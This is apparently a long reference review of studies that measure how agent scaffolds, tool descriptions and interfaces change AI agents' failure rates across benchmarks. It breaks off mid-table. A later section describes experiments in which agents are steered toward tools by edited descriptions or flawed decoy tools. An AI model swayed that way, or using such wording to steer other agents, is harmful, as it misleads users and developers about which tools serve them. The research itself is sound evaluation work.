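The ratios and intervals below are this reference's own calculation from the published counts. They compare each model's best and worst scaffold.

| Model | Failures, best scaffold | Failures, worst scaffold | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 54 (8.4%), OpenCode | 102 (15.9%), Pi | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 15 (2.3%), OpenCode | 26 (4.0%), Pi | 1.7 | 1.1 to 2.8 |
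| GLM-5.3 | 22 (3.4%), Pi | 28 (4.4%), Mini-SWE-Agent | 1.3 | 0.8 to 2.0 |

Averaged over the three models, agents failed on 7.8 percent of tasks in Pi and 4.8 percent in OpenCode, a ratio of 1.6. The scaffold still explains only a tiny share of the variance, because that share measures how well knowing the scaffold predicts the result of a single attempt. Inkling has a 92 percent chance of passing a task in OpenCode and an 84 percent chance in Pi, so the best guess for any one task is that it will pass in either scaffold.

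For the same reason, the choice of model accounts for only 2.65 percent of the variance, even though Inkling failed almost four times as often as Kimi K3 on average.

For two scaffolds that run equally often, the conversion is exact. Call the average failure rate p and the failure-rate ratio R. The variance of a pass-or-fail outcome is p(1 − p), and the variance between the two scaffolds is half the gap in failure rates, squared. Dividing the second by the first gives

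share = ((R − 1) / (R + 1))² × p / (1 − p)

For Inkling in Pi and OpenCode, R is 1.89 and p is 12.1 percent, so the choice of scaffold explains 0.095 × 0.138, or about 1.3 percent, of the variation in outcomes. The share falls to 0.29 percent in the full experiment because the other two models fail less often and their failure rates differ less between scaffolds.

The last term of the formula makes the share shrink as agents improve. The ratio is 2 in every row here:

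| Average failure rate | Failure rates in the two scaffolds | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33.3% and 66.7% | 11.1% |
| 10% | 6.7% and 13.3% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 0.67% and 1.33% | 0.11% |

A system that fails once in a hundred tasks could therefore have a scaffold problem that doubles its failures, even though the scaffold would explain only about a tenth of one percent of the variance in outcomes.

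Small failure rates also make the ratios uncertain, because precision depends on the number of failures and not the number of tasks. For two scaffolds that attempt the same tasks, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is approximately

√(tasks that failed in only one scaffold / (failures in the first × failures in the second))

For Inkling, the standard error of the log ratio is √(84 / (54 × 102)), or 0.12, so the 95 percent interval runs from the ratio divided by 1.27 to the ratio multiplied by 1.27. For Kimi K3, which failed 26 times in Pi and 15 times in OpenCode, the factor is 1.61. With so few failures, a few runs can noticeably change the ratio. In five of the Pi failures and two of the OpenCode failures, the grader crashed because the scaffold had supplied a different version of a software component. Excluding those seven leaves 21 failures in Pi and 13 in OpenCode, which lowers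 the ratio from 1.7 to 1.6.

The intervals also overstate the evidence for a scaffold effect, because the table compares the best and worst of three scaffolds, picked after the results were known. Three equally good scaffolds would produce a ratio above 1 by chance. GLM-5.3's ratio of 1.3 is compatible with no difference, while Inkling's is too large to attribute to chance in this way. The ratio for Pi relative to OpenCode also varies by model, from slightly below 1 for GLM-5.3 to 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 1.9 for Inkling.

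Cleaning the benchmark made these ratios easier to see, because a task that no agent can pass adds a failure under every scaffold and moves the ratio towards 1. If one task in ten had been impossible, Inkling's failure rates would have been about 17.6 and 24.3 percent, and their ratio only 1.4. Ratios from benchmarks with many faulty tasks are therefore probably too low.

### Ranking models and ranking model–scaffold pairs

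Scaffolds can explain a large share of the variance without distorting a comparison between models. In the first of the two invented experiments, model A leads B by 20 points in both scaffolds, because scaffold X raises both models' scores by the same amount. In the second experiment, A leads by 30 points in X and 10 in Y. With a larger interaction between model and scaffold, B would lead in Y.

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, turns this into a measure of reliability. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, apply it to 22 benchmarks, nine from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and 13 from a collection called the Harbor Index. If V stands for the variance that each source contributes, the reliability of a ranking of models is

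V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task) / tasks + V(model × scaffold) / scaffolds + V(remainder) / (tasks × scaffolds)]

The result ranges from 0, where the ranking of models is all noise, to 1, where the ranking would be the same with new tasks and new scaffolds of the same kind. The calculation leaves out the scaffold's own effect, because that shifts every model equally, but includes the interaction between scaffold and model, because a scaffold helps some models more than others.

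Adding tasks shrinks only two of the three error terms. If the model and interaction variances are equal, reliability with unlimited tasks is only 0.5 when the benchmark uses one scaffold, 0.67 with two and 0.8 with four. Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10 on the nine leaderboard benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, a web navigation benchmark, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

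Across those nine benchmarks, the reliability of model rankings ranged from that 0.148 to 0.841 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. Rankings of complete model–scaffold pairs were far more reliable, at 0.935 to 0.994. Part of the improvement follows from the definition, because when pairs are ranked, both the scaffold effect and the interaction count as real differences. Both are added to the numerator, and the interaction is no longer an error term. The higher reliability is still useful to someone choosing between finished agents, who doesn't need to know whether the model or the scaffold is responsible for the results.

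A risk model starts from the failure rate, so a ranking of models is not enough. A scaffold that makes every model fail twice as often doubles the risk without changing the ranking. The formula for the reliability of absolute scores therefore adds the scaffold's own effect and the difficulty of the tasks back into the denominator. On several of the nine benchmarks, this reliability was near zero for models.

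#### Which tasks the agents solve

Hardy and colleagues also fitted one statistical model to 29,923 runs from all nine leaderboard benchmarks, covering 54 AI models and 13 scaffolds. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On this scale, doubling the odds of failure is an equally large change at any failure rate, so effects do not shrink as agents improve.

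The standard deviation in the log-odds of failure was 0.79 between scaffolds and 0.78 between models. A scaffold one standard deviation worse than average multiplies the odds of failure by about 2.2. But the 95 percent interval for the scaffold figure is 0.06 to 1.74, which corresponds to a multiplier of 1.06 to 5.7. The estimates are too imprecise to show whether models or scaffolds matter more on average.

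The evidence about individual tasks is somewhat better. The effect of a scaffold varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 1.03, compared with 0.88 for models, and there was an 84 percent probability that the true variation was larger for scaffolds. Changing the scaffold can therefore change which tasks an agent solves without making it better overall.

Liu and Han found no repeatable pattern of this kind in their reruns, probably because their three scaffolds were all of the same type. The leaderboard, by contrast, mostly compares a general-purpose scaffold with one designed for the benchmark.

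The leaderboard also has only two or three scaffolds per benchmark, which is very few for estimating how much scaffolds vary. SWE-bench Verified Mini, the source of the 34-point gaps in the previous section, has two. Hardy and colleagues analysed its results with five statistical methods, and the scaffold's estimated share of the variation ranged from 7 to 65 percent depending on the method.

### How the shares change with the tasks and models

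Wang and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the sources of variance in outcomes. They ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for 8,025 runs. The tasks fall into four groups: clinical calculations, finding facts in long patient histories, processing clinical data and working in a browser. Averaged over the four groups, the model accounted for 58 percent of the variance, the scaffold for 12 percent, the interaction between model and scaffold for 12 percent, and differences between repeated runs for 18 percent.

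These shares differ greatly from those in SWE-Bench Pro V2, mainly because Wang and colleagues decomposed average scores. Averaging over the tasks in a group removes the differences in difficulty and most of the luck of single attempts, which together made up nearly all the variance in SWE-Bench Pro V2. The two experiments agree fairly well if the task and remainder shares are left out of the SWE-Bench Pro V2 results too. The model then accounts for 80 percent of the variance that is left, the scaffold for 9 percent and their interaction for 11 percent.

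The medical figures are averages over groups of tasks that differed widely. For patient histories, the scaffold accounted for 25 percent of the variation by itself and 40 percent with the interaction. For clinical data processing, where success was rare, reruns accounted for 40 percent and the model for 36 percent.

Much of the difference between scaffolds on calculations and patient histories came from whether the agent gave an answer at all. For the same model, the share of runs with an answer differed by up to 54 percentage points between scaffolds. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, ZeroClaw reached the one-hour time limit in 50 of 96 runs on calculations. On questions the agent answered in every scaffold, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points.

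Wang and colleagues also calculated the ratio of scaffold variance to model variance, which was 7.8 in the experiment behind the binding constraint thesis. With all five models, the ratio for medical tasks was between 0.18 and 0.64 in every group, so the choice of model mattered more than the scaffold. With only the three models featured in the main results, the ratio for patient histories rose to 1.45, so the scaffold mattered more for those tasks.

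The choice of tasks can do the same. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested five models in four scaffolds (OpenHands, Pi, DeepSeek Harness and openJiuwen) on three benchmarks. TUA-Bench covers general computer work in a terminal, ALE-CLI covers professional workflows, and Terminal-Bench 4 is a set of hard command-line tasks. They did not publish variance shares, but their scores are enough to work them out. The shares in this table are again this reference's own calculation:

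| Benchmark | Model | Scaffold | Interaction and reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| TUA-Bench (120 tasks) | 33% | 30% | 37% |
| ALE-CLI (99 tasks) | 33% | 36% | 31% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 (63 tasks) | 88% | 2% | 10% |

The models and scaffolds are the same in every row. On Terminal-Bench 4, the models' average pass rates ranged from 7 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 54 percent for GPT-6 Astra, a much larger variation than from any other source. On TUA-Bench, the models' average scores were all between 57 and 64 percent, so scaffolds account for a much larger share of the variation. A statement such as "scaffolds explain 30 percent of performance" is meaningless without a list of the models, scaffolds and tasks compared.

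Li and colleagues counted one run per task, so the last column partly reflects luck. If reruns changed 13 percent of outcomes, as in Liu and Han's experiment, luck would account for roughly a fifth of that column on Terminal-Bench 4.

### When a scaffold suits one model and not another

Scaffolds explain 2 percent of the variation in outcomes on Terminal-Bench 4, but that figure leaves out one of the clearest interactions between model and scaffold in the literature. In OpenHands, Claude Opus 5 passed 36 of the 63 tasks and GPT-6 Astra passed 31. In Pi, Claude passed 19 and GPT passed 38. Moving from OpenHands to Pi multiplied Claude's failure rate by 1.6 and GPT's by 0.8. Claude's loss of 17 tasks is much too large to be due to chance, although GPT's gain of 7 is less certain.

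Li and colleagues read matched runs to find out why some combinations work badly. Pi sets no default time limit on commands. In 34 runs on two of the benchmarks, the final command never finished, and the model received no further information. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limit on more than half of its commands in Pi, so it was less exposed to this problem.

Kimi K3, by contrast, often requested a file edit without supplying the new text. OpenHands stops an agent that keeps repeating the same failed action, and it ended 55 runs for this reason, 48 of them with Kimi K3. Only one of the 55 scored above zero. Kimi K3 avoided the error in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files. On all three benchmarks, it scored 5.6 to 11.1 points higher there than in any other scaffold.

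For each of the other four models, the best scaffold changed from one benchmark to another. Models also did not always do best with their own developer's scaffold. Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude on two of the three benchmarks, but Codex was never the best for GPT.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested formally for an interaction. GAIA is a benchmark of general research questions that require web searches, files and calculations. The study ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions, with three attempts at each. The first scaffold, ReAct, is a plain loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. The second splits the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third writes a complete plan before it executes anything.

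The largest gap was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. It was right 84 percent of the time with the planner, actor and rater and 56 percent with ReAct, so it failed 2.75 times as often with ReAct. These figures exclude runs interrupted by a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. ReAct also had a different set of tools, so comparisons with it do not isolate the effect of the loop.

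The test for an interaction gave a statistic of 83, compared with an average of about 8 expected by chance. For example, the scaffold that plans first was the best for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the harder questions, at 86 percent, 11 points ahead of the planner, actor and rater scaffold with the same tools. On the easier questions, it was the worst for Claude Haiku 4.5, 23 points behind that model's best result. Starace did not calculate variance shares, so the size of this interaction can't be compared directly with the others.

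An interaction would be manageable if it were at least stable, because a risk model could then list a separate multiplier for each model–scaffold pair. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, provide some evidence on this from 52,168 runs on six benchmarks. They measured how often a run ends normally and leaves a result that the grader can read, whether or not it is correct. For each pair they then calculated

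residual = pair's rate − model's average − scaffold's average + overall average

If a model completes 90 percent of its runs on average, a scaffold 85 percent and all pairs together 88 percent, the predicted rate for that model with that scaffold is 90 + 85 − 88, or 87 percent. If the pair actually completes 80 percent, its residual is −7 points. These residuals changed sign between benchmarks, so a pair that completed more runs than predicted on one kind of task could complete fewer on another. A list of multipliers by pair would therefore need a separate entry for each kind of task.

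## Whether scaffolds matter less for stronger models

Developers replace their models every few months, so risk analysts will often have only measurements of a scaffold's effect on an older model. The evidence only partly supports the common view that these effects shrink as models improve because a strong model can do for itself what the scaffold used to do. Scaffolding that compensates for a model's weaknesses does lose its value, but strong models can still gain a lot from a scaffold that supplies specialised knowledge, and they can lose several points in one that restricts them.

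### Shrinking gaps and the ceiling

Published results on SWE-bench Verified seem to show that scaffolds matter much less for stronger models, but they don't isolate the scaffold's effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, passed between 33.6 and 53.6 percent of the tasks across different scaffolds, a range of 20 points. Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, from 2025, passed between 73.2 and 77.6 percent, a range of 4.4 points. The Opus range covers two models, and the Sonnet range may as well, because Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

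Much of the decline is also arithmetic. As pass rates approach 100 percent, the gap between two scaffolds has to shrink, even if the ratio of their failure rates stays the same. At a ratio of 1.4, failure rates of 50 and 70 percent are 20 points apart, but rates of 5 and 7 percent are only 2 points apart, roughly the gap Liu and Han measured for Claude Opus 5.5. The ratio of the worst to the best failure rate was 1.43 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.20 for the Opus models. Had it stayed at 1.43, the Opus gap would have been 9.6 points, so about two thirds of the fall from 20 points to 4.4 would have happened anyway.

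A ratio of failure rates can understate a scaffold's benefit when a model fails at almost everything. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* cites results in which GPT-4o solved 6.7 percent of CORE-Bench's hard tasks in AutoGPT, a general-purpose scaffold, and 21.5 percent in a scaffold designed for the benchmark. The specialised scaffold more than tripled the successes, but the failure rate fell only from 93.3 to 78.5 percent, a ratio of 1.2. The ratio can therefore grow as a model improves from a very low success rate, even if the scaffold helps no more than before.

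### Native and bash-only scaffolds

A fairer test needs strong models that still fail often. The software company Ramp ran a range of models on programming tasks, each in its developer's own (native) scaffold and in a generic "bash-only" scaffold, which offers only a command line. The SWE-bench project uses a bash-only scaffold, Mini-SWE-Agent, to compare models on equal terms.

micjm's *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (2026) gives the three largest and three smallest losses from Ramp's results. The index in this table is a general score for model ability from the firm Artificial Analysis, and the last column divides the bash-only failure rate by the native one.

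| Model | Index | Native | Bash-only | Change in points | Failure-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 | 1.21 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 | 1.25 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 | 1.02 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 | 1.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 | 0.89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 | 1.02 |

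Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model in the table, lost almost no points between the two scaffolds. A ceiling effect can't explain this, because Fable failed about 27 percent of the tasks in both. If its ratio had matched GPT-6 Luna's, it would have lost 5.5 points. Similarly, in SWE-Bench Pro V2, only Inkling, the weakest of the three models, had large gaps between scaffolds.

The trend is weaker than these extremes suggest. When micjm plotted the change in pass rate against the index for 13 models, the index explained 30 percent of the variation (p = 0.051). GPT-6.1 Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost 0.8, though they have almost the same index. The developer may matter as much as the model's strength. Both models that lost 9.8 points are OpenAI's, while neither Anthropic model in the table lost more than half a point. Each developer has its own native scaffold, so a small loss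 could mean the model is strong or that its native scaffold adds little.

In a comparison of ten scaffolds on SWE-bench Pro, however, the choice of scaffold mattered at least as much for the stronger model. *Fryday #8* (Korolev, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 passed between 23.2 and 52.4 percent of tasks depending on the scaffold, and the smaller Gemma 4 26B between 15.2 and 36.0 percent. GLM-5.2 had the wider range in percentage points, and its failure rate with the worst scaffold was 1.6 times its rate with the best, compared with 1.3 times for Gemma. Part of that difference comes from the floor effect seen with GPT-4o. The odds of success with the best scaffold were 3.6 times the odds with the worst for GLM-5.2 and 3.1 times for Gemma, which is roughly the same effect.

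### Ten runs of one task

*Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?* (Jain, 2026) tested an addition to a scaffold. Agents running in Codex had to build a small web service that searches for products, calls an ordering system and publishes messages. All of them received a detailed written brief, and half also received machine-readable specifications of the service's interfaces, worked examples and tools for checking the code while they wrote it. A run succeeded only if the finished service passed all 178 acceptance tests.

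GPT-6 Luna, the cheaper of the two models, succeeded in 3 of 10 runs without the additions and in 10 of 10 with them. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 3 times in 1,000. GPT-6 Sol, a frontier model, succeeded in all 20 of its runs. The additions multiplied Sol's token use by 10.5 and raised its cost from $0.41 to $2.68 per run. With them, Luna matched Sol's success rate at $0.27 per run, so their practical benefit was to make the cheaper model good enough.

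This experiment can't show that the additions do nothing for Sol's reliability. An agent that fails 26 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of passing ten runs in a row, so ten runs could easily miss a moderate change in Sol's failure rate. The task was also too easy for Sol to show an improvement.

Luna's large gain also depends on the strict definition of success. According to *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026), a commentary by an AI agent, Luna's rejected runs still passed 94.8 percent of the functional checks. In one typical error, the service returned the wrong status code after a timeout. The specifications came with worked examples of how to handle such failures, so Luna may have needed the information more than the checking tools. The experiment provided the two together, so it can't separate their effects.

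### How much machinery a strong agent needs

Machine-learning engineering leaves strong models more room to fail. MLE-bench consists of past competitions from the website Kaggle, where an agent can earn a medal by matching the better human entries. Scaffolds for this work have become elaborate, with search trees over candidate solutions and teams of specialised agents. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, rebuilt the common components in one codebase and tested them while keeping the model, hardware and time limit fixed:

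- **Direct access to the computer.** In the simplest design, the model writes a whole program as text and the scaffold runs it. Letting the model read files and run code itself brought by far the largest gain.
- **Search rules.** Four rules for choosing which earlier solution to build on gave similar results. The widest gap was 2.7 percentile points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.4 to 6.6.
- **Autonomy.** A single 24-hour session in which the model directed its own search earned significantly more medals than any of the four rules.
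- **Teamwork.** Helper agents and parallel agents brought no significant gain. When three parallel agents could also message one another, the medal rate fell from 55.7 to 33.3 percent. Their best submissions would have earned medals 53.0 percent of the time, so most of the loss came from choosing the wrong submission.

The team then compared the single session, which they call Malena, with four published scaffolds. With GLM 5.2, Malena won medals in 62.5 percent of competitions, and the best of the four scaffolds did so in 47.1 percent. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, an elaborate scaffold called MLEvolve had a higher average than Malena, although the confidence intervals overlap. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that training models to work as coding agents has replaced much of what scaffold designers used to build by hand. They also cite Sghaier and colleagues, who analyzed 35 releases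 of programming scaffolds and found no significant improvement when the model stayed the same.

These results concern elaborate scaffolds and do not imply that the choice of scaffold stops mattering. With GLM 5.2, the best elaborate scaffold still failed 1.4 times as often as the plain session. On NatureBench, a set of open research tasks, the same model beat the best published result on 21.7 percent of tasks in Malena and 10.8 percent in MLEvolve. Adding a search tree to a strong model can make the agent worse.

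### Freehand: from crutch to cage

*Freehand* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a general argument based on the Bitter Lesson, an idea from a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton argued that building researchers' knowledge into AI systems helps at first, but that general methods eventually overtake it. Most scaffolds contain a lot of built-in knowledge. Their prompts prescribe how to approach a task, their tools and time limits restrict how the model can act, and their compaction rules determine what it remembers. Designers make these choices before the model sees the task. This helps a weak model, which would often choose worse, but it holds back a strong model, which could often choose better once it knows the task.

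Freehand, a scaffold built to test this, lets the model set its own time limit for each command and edit its own history. After each turn, it reports how much context, money and time the model has used. *Microsoft's Freehand Beats Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI* (Faisal, 2026) describes a prompt of about 200 words and a single command-line tool. Codex, by comparison, starts with about 15,100 tokens of fixed text and 23 tools.

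Zeng and colleagues compared Freehand with the native scaffolds of three frontier models in 11 combinations of model and benchmark. Freehand scored higher in all 11, by an average of 5.1 points, and cost 49 percent less. Faisal reports the widest margin, on OSWorld 2.1, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. GPT-6 Astra passed 76.2 percent in Freehand and 68.3 percent in Codex, so it failed 1.3 times as often in Codex. Freehand also beat a bash-only scaffold that kept a fixed workflow and fixed time limits, so having only one tool can't explain the whole advantage.

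The paper reports that the native scaffolds again did better with lower-tier models. *FreeHand Agent Harness Explained* (alokrm, 2026) puts their lead at 5 to 7 points, but this figure is uncertain because the source is an AI-assisted summary of secondary reports. The reversal matters more for a risk model than a shrinking effect would, because the same change of scaffold reduces failures for one group of models and increases them for another.

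The team tested its own scaffold, which is a reason for some caution. A small outside test reproduced only half of the pattern. In *The harness that decides least wins*, Alfred and Bob (2026) built a prescriptive scaffold and a minimal one, and ran two models twice on eight small tasks in each. Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 each passed all 16 attempts in the minimal scaffold. In the prescriptive one, Opus passed 15 and Haiku 14. All three failures came from a task with a 35-second build, which the prescriptive scaffold cut off after 20 seconds. Every run passed on the other seven tasks, so the prescriptive scaffold could not have improved Haiku's results on them.

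That build task shows that a preset can end up restricting the model. But leaving a decision to the model helps only if the model makes it, and a missing preset can also cause failures, as with the commands that never finished in Pi.

### Specialised tasks

Strong models can still gain a lot when a scaffold contains knowledge that they lack. *Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) started from a bash-only scaffold. For each of three kinds of work, an automated procedure analysed failures on training tasks and added tools, written advice, memory and rules that block certain actions. The team then tested the optimised scaffolds on separate tasks, including chemistry tasks, which ask which starting materials would produce a given molecule, and AppWorld, which tests the use of simulated phone and web applications.

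| Tasks | Model | Plain scaffold | Optimised scaffold | Failures, optimised ÷ plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.0% | 56.0% | 0.64 |
| Chemistry | GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.0% | 66.0% | 0.68 |
| AppWorld | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 75.0% | 91.1% | 0.36 |
| AppWorld | GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.4% | 94.6% | 1.50 |
| Spreadsheets | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.0% | 77.0% | 0.96 |
| Spreadsheets | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 84.0% | 0.94 |

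Chemistry is the clearest case in which a scaffold's benefit is smaller for the stronger model when measured in points but barely changes when measured as the share of failures removed. The optimised scaffold gained 25 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 16 for the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, which is over a third less, but it removed about a third of the failures for each.

On AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Sol had almost no failures left to remove. Its apparent loss amounts to one scenario out of 56, so the ratio of 1.50 is meaningless. The same strong model gained 16 points on one kind of task and nothing on another. The optimised scaffold also barely helped on the spreadsheet tasks, even though both models had room to improve, having failed roughly a fifth of them. Both did better when a second agent used the same advice to review each step before it ran, which raised the success rate to 86 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro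 and 88 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Automatically optimising scaffolds doesn't reliably produce such gains. *Harness Evolution, Rethought* tested this approach with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. The optimised scaffolds scored 67.4, below the unoptimised baseline of 68.2. Parallel sampling, which makes several separate attempts at a task, scored 72.3. These were general programming tasks, for which a scaffold can probably add little information that frontier models lack.

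### Reusing a measurement from an older model

An analyst should not apply a scaffold effect measured in percentage points to a different model. For a model that fails on 5 percent of tasks, adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 20-point range would predict a 25 percent failure rate in a worse scaffold, while multiplying by the ratio of 1.43 would predict about 7 percent. The ratio is the better starting point, and the chemistry results for two models suggest that it can stay fairly stable when the scaffold supplies knowledge that both models lack.

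With general-purpose scaffolds, a change that lowers one model's failure rate can raise another's. Suppose a lower-tier model fails on 40 percent of tasks in a minimal scaffold and 34 percent in its native one, a ratio of 0.85. If a frontier model fails on 25 percent in the minimal scaffold, applying that ratio gives about 21 percent in the native one, but Freehand's average result would suggest about 30 percent. In the SWE-bench Pro comparison that Korolev reports, the scaffold rankings for different models had a correlation of −0.05, so a ranking from an old model may not predict the ranking for a new one either.

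Training is one reason why old measurements of scaffolds go out of date. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (Mu, 2026) shows that a model trained in one scaffold learns to prefer the actions that scaffold favours. Comparing scaffolds with a fixed model therefore mixes what each scaffold makes possible with how well it fits the model's habits. In Mu's experiments, some new scaffolds had a higher achievable maximum than the original but did worse before the model was trained further in them. After that training, all of them beat the original.

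Developers can also train a scaffold's benefit into the model. Ye and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-9B, a small model. Its average success across the three kinds of work was 23.3 percent in the plain scaffold and 41.7 percent in the optimised ones. They fine-tuned it on runs in which a second agent had corrected its steps using the optimised scaffolds' advice, and the new version reached 44.3 percent in the plain scaffold. An analyst who applied the old ratio between optimised and plain scaffolds to this version would count the same improvement twice.

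Some parts of a scaffold should stay useful longer than others. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) suggests that detailed instructions and retrieval tricks become unnecessary as models improve, while the usefulness of parts that manage context or separate roles does not obviously depend on model strength. A task longer than the context window will need some kind of scaffold however strong the model is. Stronger models also make more ambitious scaffolds possible, and people give these models harder tasks. The failure rate on last year's tasks may then be a poor predictor of the failure rate on the tasks a new model receives, so the ratio needs to be measured again on the new tasks.

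## Experiments that edit tool descriptions, tool sets and interfaces

Comparing whole scaffolds can show that one fails more often than another, but not which part is responsible. Some researchers therefore edit one part, such as a tool's description, the set of available tools or the format of tool calls, and keep the rest fixed. These edits easily change which tools a model calls and how many of its calls are valid, but their effect on the number of completed tasks is smaller and much harder to predict.

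### How a description leads to a call

The model never sees a tool's code, so it has to decide whether and how to use the tool based on the tool's name, description and argument format.

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a poor and a better description of a tool that looks up past share prices. The poor description lists an argument called "period" and includes the instruction "Either use period parameter or use start and end", but it doesn't give the exact names of the start and end arguments or the date format. The better description calls them "start_date" and "end_date" and specifies the format yyyy-mm-dd.

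If a user asks what happened to a share price last March, either description is clear enough for the model to pick the price tool. With the better description, the model can then ask for 1 to 31 March, but with the poor one it tends to fall back on the "period" argument and request several years of prices. The tool accepts this call and returns far more data than the question needs, and truncation may then remove the prices for March.

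Other defects lead to other mistakes:

| Defect in the description | Likely mistake | Does the tool report an error? |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't explain what the tool is for | The model ignores the tool or picks another | No |
| It omits the date format | The model writes 03/04/2026, which could be in March or April | Only if the tool rejects that format |
| It gives the wrong type for an argument | The model sends text where the tool needs a number | Usually |
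| It omits that the results stop a day before the end date | The model requests one day too few | No |

A study that counts only rejected calls will miss most of these mistakes.

### SWE-agent and interfaces built for models

The idea of designing an interface for a model instead of a person goes back to SWE-agent, the 2024 software-repair scaffold in the leaderboard comparisons above. Its developers called this kind of interface an agent–computer interface. SWE-agent showed a limited number of lines of a file at a time, kept search results short and rejected edits with syntax errors. *tok* (2026), a paper about a notation for business processes, cites SWE-agent as evidence that an interface with concise feedback and guard rails "decides what the same model achieves".

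The developers also ran ablations, which remove or change one component at a time, and found that each feature raised the pass rate by a few percentage points. Their main model, GPT-4 Turbo, solved fewer than one task in five even with the complete interface. Strong models now do well with only a command line, so the ablations are better evidence that interfaces can matter than of how much they matter today.

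### Which tool the model chooses

A tool's description can affect whether a model chooses it, even when the wording adds no information about what the tool does. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) edited descriptions without changing the tools in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (later retitled *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*). Some edits raised a tool's use more than tenfold, but the overall share of correct answers barely changed, as one would expect if the competing tools were equally good. The models tested, which included GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, are now old.

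In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 10,831 MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. About 73 percent had repeated tool names, 3,449 gave a wrong meaning for a parameter, and 3,093 did not describe what a tool returns. The team then altered descriptions to test which qualities affect a model's choice. Clearly stating what the tool does and when to use it had the largest effect, at 11.6 percent, followed by accuracy at 8.8 percent. When several servers offered equivalent tools, models chose the one with a good description 72 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected by chance. A good description therefore greatly helps a developer compete for users, but it reduces failures only if the rejected tools are worse.

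Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, tested choices in which one option really was worse. They gave agents 12 working tools and added decoys, each with one deliberate flaw. For example, one decoy returned old data, and another required a password the agent did not have. Eight models each attempted 120 tasks three times, and another model graded whether they completed them.

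Claude Opus 4.8 called a decoy in 11 of its 360 runs, GPT-5.2 in 110, GPT-4.1 in 155 and the small Llama 3.1 8B in 162. The six commercial models were most vulnerable to decoys described as having superior capabilities. When asked to convert 5 miles to kilometres, GPT-4.1 called a decoy described as having "research-grade" accuracy instead of the ordinary conversion tool.

Agents that chose a decoy could still complete the task. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both completed 61 percent of their tasks, even though Gemini called a decoy in only 41 runs. Across all models, agents that later switched to a correct tool completed 52 percent of the affected tasks, compared with 16 percent for those that did not switch. Stronger models also switch more often, so switching may not explain the whole difference. GPT-5.2's completion rate was 11 percentage points lower with decoys than without them, while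 the two Claude models had no measurable loss.

Small models can be sensitive to much subtler changes. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), Phi-4 called a tool in 45 percent of attempts with one description and 92 percent with another. Moving the description into the system prompt changed the highest call rates of three small models by 24 to 51 points. Tool names matter too. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025), Llama 3.2 3B chose correctly between similar tools 65.7 percent of the time when the tools were renamed to suit the model, and 45.3 percent when their descriptions were rewritten instead. These results don't show how frontier models would respond.

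### What goes into the arguments

A model can choose the right tool and still give it the wrong arguments. In *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected 600 runs with correct arguments for each of four models. They then made 15 kinds of changes to the tool's documentation, the user's request or the results that earlier tools had returned, and checked whether the model still filled in the arguments correctly.

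The most common error was usually "task deviation", in which the arguments look normal but do not fit the task. For example, an agent might request data for the United States when the user asked about Australia. The table gives the share of runs with this error after four of the alterations.

| Model | Wrong argument types in the documentation | Wrong argument descriptions | First detail missing from the user's request | New naming style in a tool's results |
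|---|---|---|---|---|
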